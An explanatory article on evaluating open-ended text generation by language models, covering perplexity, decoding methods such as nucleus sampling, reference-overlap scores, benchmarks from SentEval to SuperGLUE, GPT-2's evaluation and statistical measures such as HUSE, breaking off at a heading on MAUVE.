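# Evaluating open-ended text generation from large pretrained language models

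## How language models write text, and what open-ended means

A language model is a system that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. It can write whole passages by adding one word at a time and recomputing the probabilities after each addition. Generation is open-ended when many different texts would be acceptable, such as a story, a news article continued from its opening line or a reply to a request for advice. Judging the results became a pressing problem in February 2019, when OpenAI presented GPT-2, whose sample article about English-speaking unicorns surprised researchers with its quality. They had to judge how good such writing was and what harm it could do, with no single correct text to compare it against.

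### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-word prediction with the phrase "so long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the system picks "all", it adds the word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next word. This repeats until the system picks a special marker for the end of the text. Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, but the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy is 27 tokens.

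The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, through the model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers in its neural network, to give the token that came next a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

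A user supplies a prompt, and the model adds a continuation. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin", because its training text contains many questions followed by answers. But pretraining alone does not make a model answer reliably. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one early GPT model continued with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old, which is a plausible next line in a list of such requests but useless as a reply. Chat assistants still write one token at a time, but to make them answer more reliably, their developers train them further on instructions paired with suitable responses and on pairs of responses where one is marked as better.

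### Perplexity

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here P(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. The product shrinks with every token, so a long text always looks less probable than a short one. Perplexity corrects for length by inverting the product and taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

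Perplexity = (1 / P(w₁ … wₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product of those probabilities is 1/64. The inverse is 64, and its cube root, 4, is the perplexity. The model did as well on this text as one that spread its probability evenly over four candidates at every step. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible.

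Researchers usually compute perplexity on a test set, which is human text that the model did not see in training. A lower score is better. Because perplexity depends on how a system splits text into tokens, Jurafsky and Martin recommend comparing only models that split it the same way. A more serious limit is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, and the model writes nothing during the test. In *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2024) note that perplexity does not necessarily track the quality of what a model writes.

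### Choosing a token

The system uses a rule called the decoding method to choose which token to write, given the probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "She opened the door and saw a", and a toy model allows only five next words, with the probabilities in the second column below. The remaining columns give each word's chance of being written under four decoding methods.

| Next word | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
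|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.50 | 1 | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.588 |
| woman | 0.20 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.286 | 0.235 |
| dog | 0.15 | 0 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.176 |
| light | 0.10 | 0 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| bear | 0.05 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt gives the same text every time, and that text tends to be bland and repetitive. It can also miss the most probable text as a whole. Suppose "man" has a probability of 0.5 and "woman" 0.2. If the most likely word after "man" has a probability of 0.2, that pair has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If some word after "woman" has a probability of 0.9, that pair has a higher probability, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, but greedy decoding misses it because it has already picked "man". Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best partial texts at each step and discarding the rest. *Neural Text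 Generation* (Xie, 2017) explains the method step by step. Beam search is the usual choice for translation.

The opposite approach is to draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that "bear" turns up one time in twenty. With a real vocabulary this works badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 an opening about the unicorns, and unrestricted sampling produced incoherent text in which "Bolivian Cavalleros" say "Lunch, marge." They attribute this to what they call the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. If unsuitable tokens hold 1 percent of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has only about a 13 percent chance of avoiding them all. Each odd word also becomes part of the context for everything after it.

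One remedy is to divide the model's raw scores by a number, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which raises "man" from 0.5 to 0.769 and lowers "bear" to below 1 percent. Temperatures near zero approach greedy choice and temperatures above 1 flatten the differences, but every word keeps some chance of being chosen.

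Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words, rescales their probabilities and draws the next word from them. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, sets a threshold p and keeps the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, p is 0.8. "Man" and "woman" together reach only 0.7, so the group also includes "dog", which brings the total to 0.85. Dividing each of the three probabilities by 0.85 gives the rescaled values in the last column.

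Unlike the top-k set, the nucleus changes size with the context. If "man" had started with a probability of 0.9, the nucleus would contain only that word, while top-k with k = 2 would still admit a second, possibly bad, candidate. If a hundred words were equally likely, the nucleus would contain eighty of them, while top-k would still admit two. Holtzman and colleagues argue that no fixed k suits both situations, because a small k produces dull text where many words are plausible, and a large k lets in unsuitable words and makes them more likely by rescaling.

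There is also a theoretical case for cutting off the tail. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the system writes has a nonzero true probability, meaning it could really occur at that point. But good words can still be cut. The nucleus in the example can never produce "She opened the door and saw a light", although nothing is wrong with that sentence.

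### What exactly gets evaluated

The same model weights can produce a repetitive loop, a plausible article or gibberish depending on the decoding method, so an evaluation of generated text always concerns the model and the decoding method together. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) defines the distribution of generated text by how likely the two together make each possible text, and compares that distribution with human writing.

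Holtzman and colleagues tested how much the decoding method matters by having the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue the opening paragraphs of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and computed the passages' perplexity under the same model. Perplexity was 1.50 for greedy decoding, 6.88 for top-k sampling with k = 40, 13.13 for nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, and 22.73 for unrestricted sampling. Human text scored 12.38. Lower perplexity is not necessarily better for generated text, because people do not keep choosing the most predictable next word. The researchers therefore compared each method's perplexity with that of human text, though a close match is only weak evidence of quality. The fifteenfold range from a single set of weights is strong evidence that an evaluation of GPT-2's writing means little unless it names the decoding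 method.

Perplexity on a test set doesn't measure any of this when researchers compute it from the model's unmodified probabilities. If they apply the decoding rule first, a single excluded word can make the perplexity infinite. For example, if the human author of the test text wrote "light" where the nucleus had excluded that word, the whole text would have a probability of zero, however well the model predicted the rest.

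### Open-ended and directed tasks

Holtzman and colleagues contrast open-ended generation with directed generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input, as in translation and summarisation. The source sentence fixes what a translation must convey, and the source document limits what a summary may contain, so a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input, is a fair guide to what the system should have produced. A story prompt constrains the output much less. Pillutla and colleagues state that open-ended generation has no correct output and name coherence, creativity and fluency as the main criteria. Becker and colleagues more recently defined it as producing new text that is constrained by a prompt and should appear coherent and fluent, which covers chat assistants as well as story writing.

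Open-endedness is a matter of degree. Two competent translators rarely produce the same sentence, and Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) point out in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that people can summarise one document in different ways. Xie counted summarisation among the more open-ended tasks. A conversation about booking a flight falls somewhere in the middle. The similarity of the acceptable answers is what matters for evaluation. Acceptable French translations of "the small dog" are nearly identical, while acceptable stories about a small dog may have little else in common.

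### Why overlap with a reference fails

The standard automatic scores for directed tasks measure how much wording the output shares with a reference. BLEU, developed for translation, measures the share of word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for very short outputs. ROUGE, common in summarisation, measures the share of word sequences in the reference that also occur in the output. Both take little computation. They were the two most common automatic measures in the papers that Becker and colleagues counted, with 69 papers for BLEU and 46 for ROUGE.

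A human author might continue the prompt "When Mara reached the lighthouse," with "the lamp was out and the keeper was gone," while a model writes "her brother stood waiting with two cups of tea." Both are good continuations, but they share no words, so the model's sentence scores zero whether we count matching words or matching word pairs. A second model writes "the lamp was the keeper and was out gone." All nine of its words match the human reference, as do four of its eight word pairs. Counting longer sequences would reveal more of the scrambling, but the first model's sentence would still score zero.

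Extra references help when the acceptable answers are similar, as in translation. Here a researcher would need a reference for everything that might plausibly happen at a lighthouse. Newer measures that compare meaning instead of spelling have the same problem, because they give high scores to paraphrases of the reference, and the model's sentence describes a different event. Pillutla and colleagues therefore consider comparison with references unsuitable for open-ended text, even when it goes beyond surface wording. Xie warned in 2017 that BLEU and ROUGE were especially problematic on more open-ended tasks. Becker and colleagues, who had nearly a decade of further papers to draw on, still report that scores of this type agree poorly with human judgement.

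### Good, varied, human-like, harmful

Without a reference text, evaluators have to decide what they want to know, and "is this model good at writing?" covers several questions that can have different answers.

A reader can judge the quality of a single passage by asking whether it makes sense, holds together and is worth reading, but needs many passages to judge variety. A model that answered every story prompt with the same polished story would satisfy each reader who read it only once. Celikyilmaz and colleagues therefore list diversity among the things that human evaluation measures badly, even with many raters.

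Judging how closely a model's text resembles human text requires a collection of each. Pillutla and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can fall short. It may often write things that people hardly ever write, such as endless loops of repeated text, or it may be unable to write things that people do write, as when nucleus sampling excludes a good word. A model that avoided both failures would not necessarily write well, because people write plenty of tedious and abusive text, and a model that matched the web exactly would produce it at the same rate.

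Harm can increase as the other qualities improve. Fabricated news reports that read well, differ from one another and pass for a journalist's work would do well on quality, variety and resemblance, and the same traits would help them deceive more readers. The harm also depends on who prompts the model, where the text appears and whether anyone believes it, so no score computed from the text alone can determine it.

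## From scoring representations to judging generated text

Before GPT-2, researchers usually evaluated pretrained language models by testing how useful their representations were for tasks with correct answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes for a word or sentence. Rising scores on these tests were the main evidence that pretraining worked. But the tests didn't involve reading text the models had written, so researchers could learn little from them about how well a model writes. This became a problem once GPT-2 could produce whole articles.

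### Scoring a frozen model

To test whether a model's vectors contain information about sentiment, a researcher first freezes the model, which means leaving its weights unchanged for the whole test. She runs a set of labelled reviews through it and saves a vector for each one, for instance by averaging the vectors of the tokens. She then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the saved vectors. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each review a probability of being positive:

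P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the review's vector, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The term w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose h is (2, −1), w is (0.8, 0.3) and b is −0.2. Then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.75, so the classifier labels the review positive. Training adjusts only w and b. The researcher then runs the classifier on reviews held back from training and reports its accuracy, the share it labels correctly. The classifier is deliberately small because a large one could learn much of the task by itself and make poor vectors look good.

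*SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) turned this procedure into a standard toolkit. Researchers had been using different classifiers and settings on small datasets, where minor differences in set-up could change the results. SentEval's tasks included classifying the sentiment of film and product reviews (negative for "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one"), identifying the type of answer a question calls for, and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. For most tasks on sentence pairs, the classifier received both vectors along with their differences and products, computed element by element. For some similarity tasks, the toolkit used no classifier and checked whether smaller angles between sentence vectors went with higher similarity ratings from people.

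On one set of film reviews, the best system trained specifically for the task reached 83.1 percent accuracy, and InferSent, a pretrained sentence encoder, reached 81.1. Averaging ready-made vectors for the individual words reached 77.4, within six points of the best system. Yet averaging cannot generate text, and it discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Spotting words such as "shallow" is probably enough to classify most reviews.

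### Fine-tuning the whole model

Researchers could also feed a frozen model's vectors into a larger system built for one task. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) did this with ELMo, a pair of language models, one predicting text from left to right and the other from right to left. ELMo's vector for a word depends on the sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". Adding these vectors to existing systems cut their errors by up to 20 percent, which would take an error rate from 10 percent to 8.

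The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled examples and changes the weights of the pretrained model itself. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI used it for GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2. They pretrained the model on more than 7,000 unpublished books, added one output layer for each task and then trained the model and the new layer together. GPT-1 beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 datasets. It could write text, but these datasets only required a label, a rating or a choice between options. In the Story Cloze Test, for example, a system chooses the right ending for a short story from two candidates. GPT-1 raised the best accuracy on this test from 77.6 to 86.5 percent.

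Google's BERT did better still, with a design less suited to writing. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it to fill in missing tokens using the words on both sides. This helps with labelling a sentence, because the whole sentence is already there, but a system that writes from left to right has no words on the right to use. Accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell from 86.5 to 77.5 percent in a version trained to use only the words to the left, as GPT-1 does, though accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.6 to 92.1. Because the feature that raised BERT's benchmark scores also made it awkward to use for writing, ranking BERT and GPT-1 by these scores would be a poor guide to which one writes better.

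Whether fine-tuning beats frozen vectors depends on the model and the task. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared both approaches. Some of their scores, out of 100, were:

| Task | ELMo, frozen | ELMo, fine-tuned | BERT, frozen | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Inference between sentences | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
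| Recognising paraphrases | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Rating similarity of meaning | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

Fine-tuning helped BERT most on the last two tasks and slightly hurt ELMo on all four. Peters and colleagues suggest that BERT benefits because its pretraining included a related task, judging whether one sentence follows another in a document, and that the two models' different network designs may also be responsible. Scores also depend on which layer the vectors come from. When Devlin and colleagues tested frozen BERT at finding names in news text, it scored 91.0 with vectors from the input layer and 96.1 with those from the last four layers, compared with 96.4 after fine-tuning. A representation score therefore depends on both the model and the method used to get answers from it, much as the quality of generated text depends on both the model and the decoding method.

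### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks into one benchmark. Systems had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a review was positive and how close two sentences were in meaning. Several tasks tested whether systems could recognize entailment, where one text must be true whenever another is. SentEval could only test models that turned each sentence into a separate vector, but GLUE accepted any system that produced answers, including fine-tuned ones. Researchers uploaded their systems' predictions to a website, which scored them, partly against secret labels, and averaged the scores, weighting each task equally.

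The best of the first systems used ELMo vectors and scored 70.0, and Wang and colleagues concluded that solving GLUE was beyond the methods of the time. GPT-1 then reached 72.8 and BERT 80.5. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated the remaining room for improvement by hiring non-experts, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples and scored 87.1. The best model scored 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and by early July, little more than a year after GLUE appeared, another had reached 88.4.

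That average hid large gaps. GLUE also came with a set of sentence pairs, not counted in the main score, for diagnosing specific weaknesses such as double negation. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.80 on these pairs and models only 0.42.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a benchmark of eight harder tasks. They required every task to have an automatic measure that agreed well with human judgement, and noted that some text-generation tasks failed this requirement because of problems with BLEU and ROUGE. The benchmark left out writing partly for this reason. Fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0, against an estimated 89.8 for people, and Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be hard to close.

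It lasted about nineteen months. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), Microsoft's model of that name, a refinement of BERT, passed the human estimate on 29 December 2020 with 89.9. A combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 soon afterwards. The combined system compares with people as follows, with the two measures averaged where a task has two:

| Task | What the system must do | People | DeBERTa |
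|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Decide whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it or neither | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier of two causes or effects | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark each proposed answer to a question as true or false | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a name missing from a statement about a news article | 91.5 | 94.3 |
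| RTE | Decide whether one text entails another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. DeBERTa scored below people on five of SuperGLUE's eight scored tasks. Its overall lead depends on MultiRC; without that task, people average 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) ranked people ahead, 88.7 to 87.6, by using a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them and so penalises a very low score more heavily. That result depends on including SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, which the official score leaves out. On the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa also leads on a geometric mean.

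The human score is uncertain. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that the RTE estimate came from 100 test items, each answered by majority vote of five workers. With 100 items and accuracy near 90 percent, chance gives a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over eight tasks reduces this error, but probably not to 0.1 point, the margin by which DeBERTa first passed the human score.

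Even a secure lead would not have shown how well DeBERTa handled language in general, since GLUE and SuperGLUE tested only particular tasks, none of which required a system to write a paragraph. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the benchmarks' creators presented them as general-purpose tests, which encouraged the idea that success on them was progress towards full language understanding.

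### GPT-2's scores and samples

OpenAI presented GPT-2 in February 2019 with a table of test scores and a selection of sample texts, rather than relying on GLUE. Both appeared in the post *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which also announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model. OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-2 for any of the tests, a condition researchers call zero-shot. The first five rows of the table below come from the post, and the last comes from the accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019).

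| Test | Measure | Previous best | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Perplexity (lower is better) | 99 | 8.6 | about 1–2 |
| LAMBADA | Accuracy | 59.23% | 63.24% | over 95% |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Accuracy | 63.7% | 70.70% | over 92% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Accuracy | 85.7% | 93.30% | 96% |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 18.3 | 17.48 | unknown |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 21.8 | 42.16 | not given |

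LAMBADA tests whether a system can predict the last word of a sentence when people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 cut perplexity on it from 99 to 8.6, which is like choosing among about nine equally likely words instead of 99. The Winograd challenge asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and GPT-2's answer was whichever reading it gave the higher probability. The challenge has only 273 questions, so the seven-point gain amounts to 19 more correct answers.

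The post listed only the tests on which GPT-2 had set a record, leaving out One Billion Word, where the model's perplexity was nearly twice the previous best. Radford and colleagues attribute this partly to the shuffling of the dataset's sentences, which removes any longer context. They also checked whether the test material appeared in GPT-2's training data. When they removed every LAMBADA example that shared an eight-token sequence with the training text, accuracy fell from 63.2 to 62.9 percent, so memorised passages explain little of that result.

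The table is good evidence that a model trained on varied web pages can predict many other kinds of text without special training, but it is not evidence of how well GPT-2 writes, because no row required the model to write more than one word. LAMBADA also counted some acceptable continuations as errors. GPT-2's accuracy was 52.66 percent at first, and most of its wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. After "she handed him the", for instance, "old" could be the next word but not the last. Filtering out common function words, which rarely end a sentence, raised accuracy to 63.24 percent.

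The samples supported a different claim, that GPT-2 could sometimes write a coherent page. OpenAI acknowledged choosing them by hand but said they were not too unrepresentative. It reported that the model seemed to produce reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical or obscure ones. Known failures included repetition, abrupt changes of topic and impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI did not define "reasonable" in its post or say how many samples anyone had judged, so the figure of one half is more an impression than a measurement.

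Samples are hard to interpret when someone has picked the best of several attempts. If half of a model's texts are reasonable, someone who generates three has an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one reasonable text. If only one in ten is reasonable, generating twenty gives about the same chance. A few good samples are therefore compatible with very different success rates. They do show what a patient user could obtain, which matters if that user can discard the failures.

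Radford and colleagues partly remedied this in the paper's appendix, where they printed unselected continuations of five random web documents alongside continuations from the smallest version of the model. GPT-2 continued a history of a military company in the style of the original, but described a captain born "in 1829 during the Revolution" who joined the army in 1836, when he would have been about seven. Five passages are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the model's prose was fluent and its facts were unreliable, which none of the scores in the table would show.

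The researchers also tested GPT-2 on specific tasks that required it to write answers. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article. The summaries had an average ROUGE score of 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article and 31.6 for its first three. They often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. GPT-2 also answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50 percent for systems that could look up documents. The researchers called its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice. Its samples could still be impressive because an invented article, such as the one about unicorns, only has to be plausible.

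### Prompting as the common interface

GPT-2's summarisation score fell from 21.4 to 15.0 when "TL;DR:" was removed from the prompt. Those few characters had indicated which task to perform, and OpenAI made specifying the task in the prompt the general method for GPT-3, a successor with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented every task as text, with no further training. To classify a film review, a user can write several reviews, each followed by its label, and then add a new review without a label. The model generates "negative" the same way it generates the next word of a story. For translation, the examples are pairs of sentences. This method is called few-shot prompting because the prompt contains a few examples.

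Prompting removed the need for a separate classifier or a fine-tuned copy of the model for each task. The same model could label reviews, answer questions and write news articles. The GPT-3 researchers also showed its news articles to human readers. Evaluators could still mark short answers right or wrong, or compare the probabilities the model assigned to the options. But users could now ask for essays as well as labels, and a model's accuracy at labeling did not show how good its essays would be.

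A prompted score also depends on how well the prompt conveys the task. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) prompted a DeBERTa model on SuperGLUE. The model's average score came close to GPT-3's with less than one percent as many weights. So BERT's descendants can also be prompted, though they were designed for other purposes. But DeBERTa scored more than 20 points higher when fine-tuned. A low prompted score may therefore mean that the prompt failed to bring out an ability that fine-tuning would have.

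### What labelled scores can still tell

A high score on paraphrase or entailment tasks shows that a classifier can use the model's representations to separate sentences that differ in meaning. That ability should help a system write consistently, but the score does not show that the system uses it when writing. The tasks use finished text written by someone else, while a model writing a story must stay consistent with its own earlier sentences for pages. The score also does not depend on the decoding method, so it would be the same whether the model's output was readable prose or endless repetition.

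Labelled benchmarks remain in use because many tasks have correct answers. A spam filter only has to produce a label, so its accuracy on labelled emails directly measures how well it works. Developers of models that generate text can also rerun a test with fixed answers cheaply after every change, without hiring readers. Such tests become less able to distinguish the best models as scores approach the maximum, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* already suggested that SuperGLUE might need harder tasks or a replacement. But researchers were still using it in 2024, and it could still show a gap of more than 20 points between prompting DeBERTa and fine-tuning it.

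## Statistical comparisons of generated and human text

A computer can compare thousands of generated passages with thousands of human ones without a correct answer for any of them. The simplest comparisons measure a single property, such as how often a passage repeats itself. Others, such as MAUVE, estimate how much a collection of generated text differs from a collection of human text. These methods usually treat human text as the target, and recent studies have tested whether text more similar to human text is also better.

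### Repetition, variety and word frequency

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number of n-grams. The text "the whale was found the whale was found the whale was found" contains eleven word pairs but only four different ones, so its distinct-2 score is 4/11, or 0.36. A text that never repeats a pair scores 1. Long texts tend to score lower than short ones because pairs such as "of the" recur in normal prose, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length.

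Researchers also compute distinct-n over a collection of replies to detect chatbots that answer everything with "I don't know". Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that a system with one memorised reply per prompt would score well if the replies differed, even though it could never give a second answer to any prompt.

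Self-BLEU uses BLEU, the overlap score from translation, to score each passage a model generates, with the model's other passages as the references. A high score means that the passages share a lot of wording.

The Zipf coefficient measures how steeply word frequency falls from the most common words to the rarest. In most large collections of text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rˢ, where r is the word's rank from most to least common and s is the coefficient. If s is 1, the second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, and the tenth a tenth as often. A higher coefficient means that the text relies more heavily on common words.

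Holtzman and colleagues computed all of these except distinct-n for the 5,000 passages they generated with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row.

| Source of text | Ends in a loop | Self-BLEU | Zipf coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
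| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Greedy decoding and beam search, which both look for probable text, often repeated the same phrases. Researchers call this failure text degeneration. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about stranded whales, beam search produced the claim that the number of whales had risen "by more than 50 per cent in the past year" four times in two sentences.

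None of these statistics is enough on its own to judge the quality of generated text. Beam search has a Zipf coefficient closer to the human value than nucleus sampling does, even though more than a quarter of its passages ended in loops. Unrestricted sampling matches the human coefficient exactly and loops slightly less often than human text does, but its continuation of the whale story described a migration of "umidauda", an animal that does not exist. Beam search also looped less as the number of candidates increased, but mainly because its passages became shorter and had less room to repeat.

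Bad text can easily match the perplexity of human text. Pillutla and colleagues showed this with a deliberately bad decoding method that chose the first 15 percent of a passage's tokens at random, then picked the rest to bring the passage's perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The resulting perplexity was within 0.05 of the human value, while that of nucleus sampling differed by 1.54.

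### Why the most probable text is not the most human

Searching harder for probable text produces worse writing, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its chance of occurring is only about 1 in 38,000. A real sequence usually has around ten tails. Each particular sequence with ten tails is less probable than 100 heads, but there are trillions of them. Similarly, most words in human writing are fairly predictable, but a few are not. Even if a model's probabilities were perfect, the most probable passage could have no surprising words and look nothing like a typical one.

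Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability GPT-2 assigned to human text kept dropping at informative words and recovering, while the probability of beam-search text stayed high. Because the human text was less probable than the beam-search text, a search that was better at finding probable text would not have chosen it. The researchers suggest that people write this way because they avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued speakers do. A writer who always chose the most expected word would tell readers very little. If they are right, training larger models to predict the next word is unlikely to make the most probable text sound human.

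The loops are also caused by a fault in the model. For the vast majority of phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tested, including randomly chosen ones, GPT-2 gave the phrase a higher probability with each repetition. Once greedy decoding has written a sentence twice, a third copy is therefore even more likely. People rarely write this way, so the model's probabilities are wrong here, whereas the coin example applies even when they are right.

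### HUSE: combining ratings with probabilities

Hashimoto and colleagues combined human judgments with word statistics in a score called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), because word statistics can't show whether a passage makes sense and human readers are poor judges of variety.

The ideal score is twice the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve when predicting whether a person or a model wrote a text, if both are equally likely. The score is 0 when people and the model never write the same text, because a perfect classifier then makes no errors. It rises to 1 when the model writes every text exactly as often as people do, since no classifier can then do better than a 50 percent error rate.

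Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best classifier needs only two numbers for each text, the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. By Bayes' rule,

P(human | text) = P_human(text) / (P_human(text) + P_model(text))

so the classifier should always choose whichever source has the higher probability. Researchers can compute the model's probability directly. To estimate the human one, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings. For comments from the website Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each sentence occurred there.

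HUSE places each sentence on a graph by its average human rating and its log-probability under the model, adjusted for length. A classifier then uses the 16 nearest sentences to predict whether a person or the model wrote it. The HUSE score is twice the classifier's error rate. Using the ratings alone gives a quality score. If adding the model's probabilities makes the classifier more accurate, the model must be underrepresenting some of what people write, so the researchers define diversity as 1 + HUSE − quality. They tested each system with 100 human and 100 generated sentences.

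| Task and method | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, temperature 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Story endings copied from training data | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
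| Newswire sentences, temperature 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

(Diversity can slightly exceed 1 in small samples.)

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 made the headlines almost impossible to distinguish from human ones by reader ratings, but it halved HUSE. The system became very unlikely to write headlines such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office", which readers had rated as typical as the system's own headline for that story. An evaluation based only on reader ratings would have shown a large improvement but not this loss. A high HUSE score is weaker evidence than a low one, though, because a classifier with more information about each text might still find differences.

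HUSE fails with decoding methods that exclude tokens. Suppose one token in twenty of a human passage falls outside the nucleus. The chance that a 200-token human passage contains no excluded token is then 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. Almost every human passage of that length therefore has zero probability under nucleus sampling, while every generated passage has a probability above zero. A classifier can separate them almost perfectly by checking for zeros, no matter how good the writing is. Holtzman and colleagues ran into this problem when top-k and nucleus sampling scored close to 0, although people preferred their output.

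Their workaround was to mix one part of the model's original distribution with nine parts of the truncated one, both when generating the text and when scoring it. Nucleus sampling then scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94 and unrestricted sampling scored 0.67. The commonly used k = 40 scored only 0.19. These scores are good evidence against small values of k, but the gap between 0.97 and 0.94 is too small to show which of the top two methods is better. The scores are also for the mixed methods, which can produce words that ordinary nucleus or top-k sampling would exclude.

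### How MAUVE works

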